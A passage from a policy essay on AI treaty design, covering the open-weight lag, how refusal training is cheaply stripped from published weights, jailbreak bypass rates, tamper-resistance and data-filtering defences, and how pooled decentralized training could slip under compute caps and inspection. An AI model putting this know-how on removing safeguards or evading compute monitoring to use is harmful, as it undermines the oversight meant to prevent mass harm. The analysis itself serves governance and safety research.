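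The lag stays at its present size only because some companies choose to give their models away. Meta's Llama models led the open field in 2024, but in April 2026 the company offered Muse Spark only as a service. Alibaba did the same with Qwen 3.6 Plus. Moonshot published Kimi K3, but its license requires large hosting businesses to sign a separate agreement, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Moonshot evidently wants to recover some of the income it gives up by publishing the model. If the three or four strongest publishers all followed Meta, the lag would begin to grow at once, even if what developers can build stayed the same.

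### Who publishes strong weights

Few companies release open-weight models near the frontier, and most of the leading ones are in China. Counting only Chinese open-weight models barely changes the results of the 17-benchmark analysis from July 2024 onward, so open-weight models from other countries have added little to the open frontier since then.

| Country | Publisher | Recent open-weight models |
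|---|---|---|
| China | Moonshot | Kimi K3 (July 2026), Kimi K3.1 Pro (weights in November 2026) |
| China | Z.ai | GLM-5.2 (June 2026), GLM-5.3 (August 2026) |
| China | DeepSeek | V4-Pro (April 2026) |
| China | Alibaba | Qwen models, except some of the strongest |
| France | Mistral | Large 4 (October 2026) |
| United States | Amazon | Ergo (December 2026) |
| United States | Google | Gemma 4 31B (April 2026) |
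| United States | OpenAI | gpt-oss-120b (August 2025) |

If Chinese companies stopped publishing tomorrow, the open frontier would not vanish, but the next strong release would probably come from further behind.

The best argument that a treaty can still work is that the table lists so few publishers. An agreement that bound only China and the United States would cover all of them except Mistral.

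### What a freeze would do

If governments agreed to stop training models more capable than today's best and everybody complied, the best closed models would stop improving. Open-weight models could keep improving toward that level, since they would still be some months behind. Models that anyone could already download would stay public because, as AISI points out, a developer that has released a model's weights can no longer withdraw the model or control who uses it.

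The speed at which open-weight models caught up with a frozen frontier would depend on where the treaty set its training cap. A cap of 10^25 FLOP, which PauseAI has proposed, would forbid a training run the size of GPT-5's but allow one the size of Kimi K2.5's, although the two models are less than two points apart on Epoch's index. Open developers could therefore continue almost as before. In April 2026 their models were about eight points behind, and at the pace they were then improving, they would have reached the frozen frontier in about seven months.

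The MIRI draft's training cap of 10^24 FLOP would also bind open-weight developers, since K2.5 took nearly six times that much. They would have to rely on smaller runs, post-training and distillation. The owners of closed models could keep running them, so open-weight developers could still train on their outputs. Catching up would take longer, perhaps much longer, but the closed models would no longer be improving.

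A company could also close the gap in one day by publishing a closed model's weights. The MIRI draft would let it do so the day after the freeze with any model trained beforehand, including finished models that were never released and may be better than anything on sale. This is tolerable under a treaty meant to prevent superintelligence, as long as the best models that exist at the freeze are safe to publish. A treaty meant to prevent mass harm must also stop publication before an open-weight model reaches the dangerous level. Open-weight models had matched the hacking ability that closed models showed in April 2026 by November, so it is too late to stop that ability from being published.

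## What happens to a model's safeguards once its weights are public

Some of a model's safeguards stop working as soon as its developer publishes the weights, and anyone who has the weights can remove the rest, usually at low cost.

### Safeguards that stay with the provider

A company that sells access to a closed model adds protections that are separate from the model itself. It can filter what users type and what the model returns, verify customers' identities, monitor for abuse, and cut off customers.

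A company can also withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI restored the old one. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, contrast this with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which had more than 3 million downloads a month. OpenAI could stop offering those weights, but it cannot delete the copies people have already downloaded.

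None of these protections is part of the weights. A developer can publish a filter alongside its model, and the French company Mistral has released one that screens text and images, but whoever runs the model can leave the filter out. A filter is useful to a business that wants to keep its customers out of trouble, but it doesn't restrict a user who doesn't install it.

The publisher also can no longer see how people use the model. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the publisher can no longer detect abuse or trace an incident back to a user. Their view deserves some credence because Z.ai, which publishes the GLM models, wrote the framework with the safety organization Concordia AI.

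Some releases depend heavily on safeguards. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Publishing the weights of such a model would be a very different decision from selling access to it behind filters.

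### Why trained refusals come off

The safeguards that come with the weights are the ones a developer trains into the model, mainly a tendency to refuse harmful requests. A model learns most of what it knows in the main training run, from trillions of tokens of text. The developer then uses a much smaller amount of training to teach it what to refuse. This mostly affects when the model uses its knowledge and leaves the knowledge in place, so a person who wants a hacking assistant only has to undo the refusal training and doesn't have to teach the model to hack.

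Refusals are shallow enough that people sometimes remove them by accident. Tse and colleagues report that fine-tuning a model on common, harmless data can weaken its safeguards. In a 2026 pilot study of terrorist misuse, models complied with 17% of harmful requests when the stated reason was causing harm and 42% when it was doing research. The technical content of the requests was identical, so the models already contained the knowledge.

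Deliberately removing a model's safeguards is cheap. In an early demonstration, researchers spent less than $200 to cut the refusal rate of a 70-billion-parameter open-weight model to about 1%. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, puts the cost for GLM-5.3 at about $1,200. That figure comes from a personal blog and is only a rough guide, but a small criminal group could afford ten times as much. Researchers have also removed the safeguards from a much larger model, Moonshot's Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters.

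Removing the refusals from a very large model often makes it worse at other things, which hinders misuse. Running such a model also takes expensive hardware, so Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest open-weight models to come mainly from well-resourced groups.

Once one person has removed a model's safeguards and uploaded the modified weights, everyone else can download them as easily as the original, so attackers generally don't need to repeat the work. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

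### How published models behave before anyone changes them

Some attackers would not need a modified copy, because several of the strongest open-weight models already refuse very little. The nonprofit SaferAI tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on offensive hacking and on biology with both peaceful and harmful uses. The model refused none of the tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test.

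The US government's testers at CAISI gave GLM-5.2 thirty hacking requests with an openly malicious purpose, and it refused most of them. It still refused most of them when the testers added the most effective of thirty public jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. But it refused none of the ten tasks that involved building working exploits without any malicious framing.

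The two sets of results are probably consistent, because GLM-5.2 seems to react much more to stated bad intentions than to dangerous work, and SaferAI's tasks presumably involved dangerous work without stated bad intentions. This kind of safeguard mainly stops attackers who say they intend harm.

CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones, and in more detail. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so this is not evidence of how much the model would help someone make a weapon.

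GLM-5.3 was more capable, but its safeguards were still weak. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past them between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, so the comparison favors their employer, but their affiliation doesn't easily explain such high bypass rates. The rates are also worrying because GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits. It did so in 50 of 410 attempts in a test on known flaws in the Chrome browser, against 56 for Claude Mythos Preview.

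Z.ai at first gave only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3, in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). These restrictions could protect the public only until Z.ai published the weights.

The pilot study of terrorist misuse covered nearly 2,500 graded responses from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. Each test was a single question with no follow-up and no jailbreak, which is about the easiest test a safeguard could face. Around a third of the responses gave real help with making a weapon or planning an attack, beyond what an ordinary web search would return. Fifteen percent of the responses contained a warning that the request was dangerous, followed by an answer to it.

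Two of the 27 models were copies whose safeguards somebody had deliberately removed. One complied with 89% of requests and the other with all of them. Two models are a tiny sample, and graders judged what counted as "real help", but nothing in the result suggests that any protection survived.

The safest models in the pilot were Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi. A developer that publishes its weights can evidently train a model to refuse well, but it can't stop others from removing the refusals.

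### Attempts to make safeguards last

Researchers have tried to improve tamper resistance, the degree to which a model's safeguards survive deliberate changes to its weights. Casper and colleagues write that people can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data, so the realistic goal is to make this take a lot of both.

One approach is to train the model to resist later changes. The developer simulates attacks during training and adjusts the weights to slow those attacks down. These defenses have often held up against the attacks simulated in training but have done much worse against attackers who adapted. The developer also can't change the weights once they are released, while an attacker can try as many variations as they like in private and needs only one to work.

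Another approach, unlearning, tries to delete dangerous knowledge from a finished model. Casper and colleagues report that knowledge is hard to remove once a model has absorbed it. Models that appear to have forgotten something have often recovered it after a little more training. Reliable unlearning would be far better than refusal, because the model would no longer have the dangerous knowledge to give out. But an open developer's effort to weaken an ability may leave much of it intact, as Moonshot's did with hacking in Kimi K3.1 Pro.

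The most promising approach is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data with text about biological threats filtered out. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training. The filtered models knew much less about the dangerous topics and were about as good at everything else. They also resisted further training on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times better than earlier defenses.

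Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) dispute that result in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They argue that removing harmful information does not guarantee slow recovery, and that filtering may have contributed little to the resistance O'Brien and colleagues measured.

Even at face value, the result offers limited protection against a determined group. By the rule of thumb for training computation, training a model of that size on 300 million tokens takes 6 × 6.9 billion × 300 million, or about 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP. Sixteen undeclared H100s would finish in about half an hour, which is far short of a barrier that could last for years. The defense may withstand more training than O'Brien and colleagues tested, and a large collection of text on biological threats is probably harder to get than the chips.

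Filtering has other weaknesses. A filtered model can still use dangerous information if someone supplies it, for example through a search tool. The filter that O'Brien and colleagues built also removed many harmless documents. Results vary with the details, and OpenAI's researchers found that the filtering they tried on gpt-oss was ineffective.

Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering seems to work for whole fields of science but not for broad tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to refuse. (Casper and O'Brien also worked on *Deep Ignorance*, so they are not neutral judges.) They leave open whether it could work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. This uncertainty is unfortunate because open-weight models catch up quickly at hacking.

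One advantage of filtering for a treaty is that inspectors could check it. The MIRI draft gives inspectors supervised access to training data, which they could search for material on pathogens, although the draft does not call for such a search.

### Closed models' safeguards also fail

Closed models are not safe either. The Next Web reports that the nonprofit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of request, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Researchers have also removed a commercial model's refusals for a few dollars, using a fine-tuning service sold to ordinary customers. Someone planning an attack might well find it easier to trick a closed model than to set up a large open-weight one.

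I's true that closed models fail, but their providers can do something about it.

The provider of a closed model can find abuse in its logs, block the method used and ban the customer. Anthropic, for example, invites security researchers to submit possible jailbreaks of the hacking safeguards on its Claude Fable 5 model for review. A provider can repair a flaw in a closed model once it finds it, but it cannot repair the copies of a published model that other people hold, so the flaw lasts as long as anyone keeps a copy.

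This advantage exists only if providers use it. Hundreds of jailbreaks in two leading products suggest that some companies do not search very hard for weaknesses. A treaty that relied on closed models would have to require their owners to meet a standard for monitoring and repair.

Weak refusals can also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke into its systems in July 2026, and a model that refused all hacking work would have been little help. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that systems which stop one attack can go on to stop millions. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Both could be right about different victims, since a technology company with its own security engineers can start using an open-weight model the same day, but most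 hospitals have nobody to do that.

### Testing the worst case before release

If users can remove a model's safeguards, the developer should find out what the model can do without them before publishing it. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss in 2025. Its researchers simulated a well-funded attacker by fine-tuning the model to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking. The fine-tuned model did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged to be below its threshold for high risk in both areas. It was slightly better at biology than existing open-weight models, but did not substantially advance the open frontier. OpenAI took these results into account when it decided to publish gpt-oss.

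This is a much better test than counting refusals, and few attackers could match OpenAI's skill at training models. But the developer chooses the attack, grades the outcome, and has a commercial interest in the result. The result also becomes outdated as fine-tuning methods improve, while the published weights remain available.

If publishers judge each new model only against the open-weight models already available, a series of small increases in danger, each acceptable on its own, can add up to an unacceptable increase. A fixed limit would prevent this, but Tse and colleagues note that nobody has yet set risk thresholds specifically for open-weight models.

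Worst-case tests, in which a model's safeguards are removed, remain rare, even among governments. When CAISI measured models' abilities, it turned off the closed models' external filters but left every model's trained refusals in place. It did not test any copy of GLM-5.2 without those refusals, and it describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 also examined the model with its safety training intact. The White House's voluntary scheme for reviewing frontier models for hacking risk reportedly did not cover open models when The Next Web wrote about it.

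Publishers may be starting to accept that they can't rely on safeguards once a model's weights are public. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 without a safety framework, but has since written one with Concordia AI that acknowledges malicious users can strip out safeguards. The framework concludes that an open-weight model should trigger concern at a lower level of ability than a closed one, because the developer has no controls left after release.

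### What a treaty would have to measure

A treaty could require every published model to refuse dangerous requests. This would stop people who act on impulse or can't be bothered to look for a modified copy. But the people the treaty is mainly meant to stop would remove the safeguards themselves or download a copy from someone who had.

Under a treaty meant to prevent mass harm, regulators have to judge an open-weight model before publication, because nobody can recall the weights afterwards, and they have to judge it by what it can do with its safeguards removed. They might therefore allow one company to sell access to a model behind well-run filters but forbid another to publish the weights of an equally capable model.

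The conditional treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose could accommodate this fairly easily, since its safety institutes could use their access to a model to remove its safeguards and test it without them. The MIRI draft would need a new article, since it does not restrict publication. Either treaty would also need legal power over publishers.

The institutes would have to decide how much computing to use when they try to make a model dangerous. A sensible minimum is the amount an outsider could use without being noticed. Under the MIRI draft that is 10^22 FLOP, about 800 times the largest attack in *Deep Ignorance*, and a group willing to break the rules could use ten times as much. If the institutes tested with much less than 10^22 FLOP, they could approve a model that somebody then turns into a weapon using permitted or undetected computing. Any government could afford a test of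 that size, but it would take up part of the release lag and require people who are good at making models dangerous.

A strict test would also block models that most people would use harmlessly. Open weights let hospitals keep patient data on their own machines and let researchers study models that companies would otherwise keep closed. This is a good reason to limit the test to a few abilities that could cause mass harm.

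## Training large models on pooled computers over the internet

Decentralized training could hide a large run from inspectors who look for big sites. This is harder and more wasteful than using a data center. Even so, by March 2026 a network of strangers had trained a model using about half the computing power at which the MIRI draft's ban begins.

### Why training normally needs one site

A model learns from its data in batches. After each batch, the chips calculate how to adjust every weight so that the model would have predicted that batch slightly better. This set of adjustments is called the gradient. The simplest way to divide the work is to give each group of chips a full copy of the model and its own share of the batch. All the groups then have to average their gradients before they start the next batch, or the copies would become different models. A gradient contains one number for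 every weight, so each group has to send a file as big as the model.

Inside a data center, chips exchange these updates several times a second over special cables. Ege Erdil of Epoch AI explained in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* that distance adds delays at every connection. He thought training a frontier model on a network of ordinary computers was almost impossible.

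A calculation in Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) illustrates the difficulty of training a large model over home internet connections. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of up to 63 million, or about 235,000 updates. If each number in the gradient takes 32 bits, one copy is about 21 trillion bits, which must be sent out and back for each update. A typical home connection uploads 60 million bits per second, so a single update would take eight days and all 235,000 would take about 5,000 years. The largest model that could synchronize over that connection in under ten minutes has about 600 million parameters.

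### How to train over a slow connection

Sharing updates less often saves the most time. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo ("distributed low-communication" training). Each participating computer or cluster (a node) trains its own copy of the model for many steps without communicating with the others, before the nodes combine their accumulated changes. The researchers used up to 500 local steps between exchanges with a small loss of quality. Sharing one five-hundredth as often would cut Epoch's estimate from 5,000 years to about ten.

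The nodes can also send smaller files. They can round each number to 8 or 4 bits, or send only the largest changes and save the rest to add to a later update. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that does both. It divides most of the update into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sends the 64 largest from each, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position. Each block then takes 896 bits instead of 131,072, which makes it 146 times smaller. In theory, combining this compression with 500 local steps would reduce the 5,000 years to less than a month. But nobody has shown that such extreme settings work together on a model that large, and Lidin and colleagues synchronized every 30 steps. A later version of DiLoCo saves more time by sending part of the update while the chips continue training.

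None of this helps a node that cannot hold the model. At 16 bits per weight, DeepSeek-V3 takes up 1.3 terabytes, slightly more than the combined memory of sixteen H100s, and training needs several times that. The alternative is to split the model so that each machine holds a few layers and passes its intermediate results to the next. Slow internet connections make this difficult, but it gets easier as models grow. Doubling a model's width roughly doubles the traffic between machines and quadruples the computation each machine does, so the machines spend a smaller share of their time waiting. The startup Pluralis Research found a way to compress the intermediate results up to 100-fold and trained an 8-billion-parameter model this way.

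Reinforcement learning is the easiest stage of training to spread across many computers. The model generates many answers to each problem, a program scores them, and training makes better answers more likely. Most of the computation goes into generating the answers, which thousands of computers can do with little communication. They download new weights now and then and send back text. They can also work with weights that are a few updates old.

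Training this way lowers the model's quality. Going from one node to eight under DiLoCo has about the same effect as dividing the training computation by 1.5, according to experiments that Epoch AI cites. If each further eightfold increase had the same effect, a network of 10,000 nodes would need six times as much computation as a data center to produce an equally good model. The penalty seems to shrink as models get larger, though researchers have measured it only on fairly small ones.

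### What pooled runs have produced

The table lists the main runs. The figures for Consilience and Orion-100B come from the rule of thumb for training computation.

| Run | Organizer | Parameters | FLOP | Contributors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Prime Intellect | 10 billion | 6 × 10^22 | Approved groups, up to 14 nodes of eight H100s |
| Protocol Model | Pluralis Research | 8 billion | Between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 | Small nodes, each with part of the model |
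| Consilience | Nous Research | 40 billion | 2.9 × 10^23 | Approved groups |
| INTELLECT-2 | Prime Intellect | 32 billion | Further training of an existing model | More than 800 nodes |
| Covenant-72B | Covenant AI | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10^23 | Anyone with eight B200 chips |
| Orion-100B | Macrocosmos | 100 billion | 7 × 10^20 | 48 separate A100 chips |

Some of these models are less capable than their parameter counts suggest. Lidin and colleagues tested Consilience after it had trained on 1.2 trillion tokens, and it scored 24% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions with four options each, which is no better than guessing. Meta's Llama 2 7B, a much smaller model from 2023, scored 42%. INTELLECT-2 was made by applying reinforcement learning to an existing open-weight model, and Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, cite later tests in which it did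 slightly worse than that original model. They don't know whether the decentralized method caused this, since the same tests cast doubt on other reinforcement learning too.

The main achievement in this kind of training is Covenant-72B, which was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens and scored 67% on MMLU. That is slightly above Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a data center on nearly twice as much data, though Covenant-72B did a little worse on some other tests. The run began in September 2025, according to Templar's *Checkpoint One*. At least 70 participants contributed over the following months, about 17 of them at any one time, and they could join or leave as they liked. In each round the nodes trained for 20 minutes and synchronized for 70 seconds, whereas INTELLECT-1, a model one-seventh the size, had needed more than eight minutes to synchronize. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*,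 still called Covenant-72B "a bit old fashioned", and its quality is similar to that of models people used in 2023 or 2024.

Later projects in 2026 were mostly demonstrations. Cruz's *Orion-100B* describes splitting a 100-billion-parameter model across 48 single A100s, an older Nvidia chip, in five American data centers. Training ran at about 65% of the speed it would reach with the chips in one place, which is impressive for a method that many researchers had dismissed. But Macrocosmos stopped the run after two days and 1.1 billion tokens to save money, so it produced no useful model. At the 9,000 tokens per second that Cruz reports, the chips would take about six years to reach 10^24 FLOP. Victor's *Bittensor This Week*, a column on a site that promotes one of these networks, reports a demonstration with a 176-billion-parameter model on four nodes.

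### Companies that spread training over their own sites

Large AI companies use some of the same methods, for different reasons. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several data centers, and Google did the same with some of its Gemini models. Kryś and colleagues propose calling training "distributed" when one organization coordinates several distant data centers, and "decentralised" when a community contributes the computers and nobody is in charge.

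The company-run version is well ahead. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, over connections of 2 to 5 billion bits per second. In simulations with eight data centers, the new method cut the bandwidth needed from 198 billion bits per second to 0.84 billion. Sites no longer wait for one another, so training continued when the researchers deliberately disabled whole groups of chips, which later rejoined. Models trained this way averaged 64.1% on a set of benchmarks, compared with 64.4% for ordinary training.

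Companies want to spread training across many sites mainly because no single place can easily supply enough electricity. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt training run across 23 sites in the eastern United States, connected by 4,800 kilometers of dedicated optical fiber. The network would add less than 1% to construction costs. But even the smallest site would draw 300 megawatts, which would be impossible to hide.

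Spreading a training run over such sites therefore does little to help a company escape a treaty. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study how governments can control computing, told Transformer that only about a dozen companies own enough chips for frontier training, regardless of how many buildings they use. A government that wanted to cheat is a harder case. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers a government that divides a run among 20 data centers at an extra cost of 30%, and concludes that it could easily afford this.

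### How far volunteers are from the frontier

According to Epoch AI, the largest decentralized runs as of December 2025 had used about a thousandth of the computing that went into the largest models, such as xAI's Grok 4. But decentralized runs had grown about 600,000-fold since 2020, or roughly 20-fold a year, while frontier runs were growing fivefold a year. If both trends held, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year and close in about five and a half years, in 2031.

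Epoch doubts that both trends will hold, because volunteers would run out of chips. It uses two older networks to estimate how many chips they could gather. Folding@home, in which people donated spare computer time to simulate proteins, peaked at 2.43 × 10^18 operations per second. In 100 days, a network that size could complete a run of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly what OpenAI used for GPT-4. Bitcoin miners, who earn money for their work, have about $30 billion of equipment. The same money would buy an AI data center of about one gigawatt, enough for a run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

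Both comparisons overstate what pooled computers could do for training. Kryś and colleagues point out that training a model is very different from simulating proteins, so Folding@home's raw speed doesn't directly show how fast a similar network could train one. Bitcoin machines can't train models at all, so that comparison shows only how much equipment people will buy when a network pays them.

Epoch concludes that decentralized runs could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000 but will not catch the frontier this decade. It expects the current pace of growth to last three to six years. That looks too long, since runs growing 20-fold a year would reach the lower limit in just over one year and the upper limit in under three. The pace may already have slowed. On the earlier trend, the largest decentralized run would have passed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2026, but no finished run larger than Covenant-72B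 seems to have appeared.

The conclusion is probably right, and it is reassuring for anyone worried that volunteers will build superintelligence before the big companies do, but a treaty changes the comparison between the two groups.

### How far volunteers are from a treaty cap

An effective treaty would stop the largest legal training runs from growing, so volunteers pooling their computers would only have to reach the treaty's compute cap to catch up. The largest pooled runs in Epoch's survey used at most 6 × 10^23 FLOP, within a factor of two of the 10^24 FLOP cap in MIRI's draft treaty. If pooled runs kept growing at their past rate, their compute would double about every twelve weeks.

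Epoch estimates that Templar, the network that trained Covenant-72B, was running at 9 × 10^17 FLOP per second in late 2025. At that speed, it would pass the 10^24 FLOP cap in about 13 days. The estimated speed is almost certainly too high, because it implies that the whole Covenant-72B run would have taken six days, when it took months. Lidin and colleagues published details that allow a better estimate. Each node processed 192 sequences of 2,048 tokens per step and took 30 steps per round, so 17 nodes processed about 200 million tokens per round. Multiplying by 6 and by 72.7 billion parameters gives 8.7 × 10^19 FLOP per round. Each round lasted a little over 21 minutes, so the network ran at about 6.9 × 10^16 FLOP per second and would take about 170 days to reach the cap.

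| Size of run | At Covenant-72B's pace | At Epoch's figure for Templar | At Folding@home's peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP (MIRI cap on further training) | 17 days | 31 hours | 11 hours |
| 10^24 FLOP (MIRI cap on all training) | 170 days | 13 days | 5 days |
| 10^25 FLOP (PauseAI's proposal) | 4.6 years | 4 months | 7 weeks |
| 10^26 FLOP | 46 years | 3.5 years | 16 months |

Even the slow column is a problem for the MIRI draft, since 170 days is not long for a group determined to break the rules. Raising the cap to 10^25 would make it much harder for today's volunteer networks to reach, but it would also let companies train far more capable models, which would sacrifice some of the treaty's purpose.

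However, passing the cap would not make the volunteers' model dangerous. Some of their computing would be wasted, and they would spend months training a model from scratch at 10^24 FLOP that was worse than models anyone can already download for free, such as Kimi K2.5. This kind of training becomes important if a treaty lasts for many years and the computing needed for a given ability keeps falling. It would also matter more, as Kryś and colleagues note, if the companies that now publish strong weights stopped doing so.

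The MIRI draft's lower cap, which limits further training of older models, is its weaker point. Volunteers could download a strong open-weight model and improve it by reinforcement learning, the training stage that is easiest to distribute over the internet. Skilled developers can improve a model a lot through further training, as happened with GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. INTELLECT-2 suggests that volunteers may lack those skills, and a model with a trillion parameters is too big for most of their machines. But a network training at Covenant-72B's pace would exceed this cap in 17 days.

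Few people have a good reason to pool computers as long as they can legally rent a cluster. Marin, an open project that began at Stanford University, has only ten full-time staff. According to Hall's *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (2026), in August 2026 it started training a model with 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active on each token, and planned to use 18 trillion tokens over about three months. That is about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, well over the MIRI cap. Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026) reports that the work runs on eleven Nvidia systems of 72 chips each. Inspectors would easily find such a cluster, and a treaty would stop such training. Some people who now work on projects like Marin would then have a reason to pool their computers.

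### The people and companies behind the networks

Today's decentralized training networks involve many people whom a regulator could contact. Kryś and colleagues found in 2025 that no training network was yet fully decentralized, and they estimated that startups in the field had raised about $145 million from investors. Supporters nonetheless often say that no government can control decentralized training, and some intend that result. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) presents decentralized training protocols as a direct attack on the computing bottleneck that regulators rely on.

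Covenant-72B, the most open of the large runs, depended on several central services. A program called a validator scored the updates and chose which ones to include in each round. Participants stored their updates in accounts with Cloudflare, an American internet company, at addresses everyone on the network could see. They earned tokens through Bittensor, which recorded their identifiers on a blockchain (a shared public ledger). A government could bar exchanges from trading the tokens, prosecute Covenant AI's staff, or order Cloudflare to close the accounts.

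A dispute in April 2026 showed how much depended on particular people. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reported that Covenant AI had left Bittensor and accused Bittensor's co-founder, Jacob Steeves, of keeping control of a supposedly decentralized network. Bittensor's token lost 15% of its value. Steeves denied that he could suspend payments to Covenant AI's part of the network, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026).

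The aftermath is less encouraging for regulators, because within days the same part of Bittensor had a new training system that pays whoever submits the best model. TAO Daily's *Teutonic Is Live* (2026) quotes a promise to train a trillion-parameter model, which should be taken as advertising. But the new system has produced a 10-billion-parameter model, according to Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*. Shutting down one company might therefore only interrupt a network whose software and members remain.

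The hardware is also easier to govern than the word "volunteer" suggests. Each Covenant-72B node had eight B200s, equivalent in computing power to about 18 H100s, so every node would have exceeded the MIRI draft's 16-chip limit. Renting such a node costs about $50 an hour, and Cruz complains that "almost no one can join" on those terms. (Macrocosmos promotes smaller nodes, so it benefits from the comparison.) Renting seventeen of these nodes for the 170 days needed to reach the cap would cost about $3.5 million.

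People will spend heavily to supply computing when they expect tokens in return. Long (2024) makes this point in favor of decentralized training in *Decentralized Training Looms*. He notes that Folding@home at its peak had about a hundredth of the computing that Meta planned to buy in a single year, while Bitcoin miners drew about 17 gigawatts on average in 2022. He concludes that networks that pay contributors can grow far larger than those that rely on goodwill. But a treaty would disrupt payments first. Exchanges would drop a token whose purpose was illegal training, and most companies with spare chips would not risk prosecution for it. Bitcoin is therefore a poor guide to how much computing an outlawed network could gather. Even Folding@home is probably too optimistic a comparison, since its volunteers were helping medical research and did not risk prosecution.

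An outlawed network would also have trouble finding members. To grow large, it would have to recruit in public, which would let police and saboteurs join too. When Macrocosmos opened its first network to anyone in June 2025, the network collapsed almost at once from overload and deliberate attacks.

A training run at the MIRI cap doesn't need many participants. Covenant-72B had about 17 nodes working at a time, and 17 well-funded groups could find one another privately, without tokens or a public ledger. Such a private network is a much smaller danger than a public one on the scale of Bitcoin, but it is harder to stop by putting pressure on companies.

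### Finding a secret network

Simulations in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, which Rahman (2026) wrote for MIRI, suggest that a well-funded developer could exceed the 10^24 cap by pooling clusters that each stay under the 16-chip limit. They extrapolate from much smaller experiments, so the details are uncertain, but the general finding agrees with the results of Covenant-72B's public training run.

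Rahman does not think this makes a treaty hopeless. He rates two measures as highly effective against non-state actors: a registry of chips that can verify their location, and rewards for whistleblowers. Decentralized training wastes some computing power, so it needs more chips than training in a data center, and a registry makes those chips hard to collect. Decentralized training also takes more people to buy, install and maintain equipment in many places, and any one of them might report the others. He rates surprise inspections and a memory limit on undeclared clusters as moderately effective. The limit would force participants to train smaller models or accept more waste. Whistleblower rewards are much less effective against a government that cheats, since its employees have more to fear.

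Monitoring internet traffic is probably useless for detecting this kind of training. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that internet providers could look for suspicious patterns, but concedes that competent groups might evade detection. Rahman rates the idea very low, because providers can't read encrypted traffic and these runs need no more bandwidth than many households have. INTELLECT-1's nodes, for example, contacted one another only once every 38 minutes. Limiting everybody's bandwidth would work better against private groups, but Rahman rejects it as an extreme burden on everyone else.

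*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites Milton Mueller's view that AI computing is just distributed computing, and that governing it would require an unrealistic degree of control over computers in general. This objection is strong against a treaty that tries to control every graphics card, but weaker against one that tracks only specialized AI chips, because serious pooled training still depends on them. Kryś and colleagues expect export controls on chips to remain useful, since the new methods let people use scattered chips without reducing the number they need.

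They are more worried about what happens after training. A network that could train a model without any central point might also run it that way, and then no company or government could switch it off. They also see benefits that would be lost under a ban. Hospitals or companies could help train a shared model without handing over their private data, for example, and communities could own models that don't depend on a few large firms. A treaty could preserve some of these benefits by licensing pooled runs below the cap, much as the MIRI draft treats other medium-sized training.

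The registry's one serious weakness for now is that many chips already in use lack the firmware needed to verify their location. A secret network could also mix old, untracked chips with newer ones, so Rahman expects the weakness to last as long as the current generation of hardware is useful.

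## How the computing needed for a given ability falls

Treaty limits on training count operations and chips, but developers keep finding ways to get more ability out of each operation. If an ability takes C0 FLOP today and the requirement falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years it takes

C(t) = C0 / g^t

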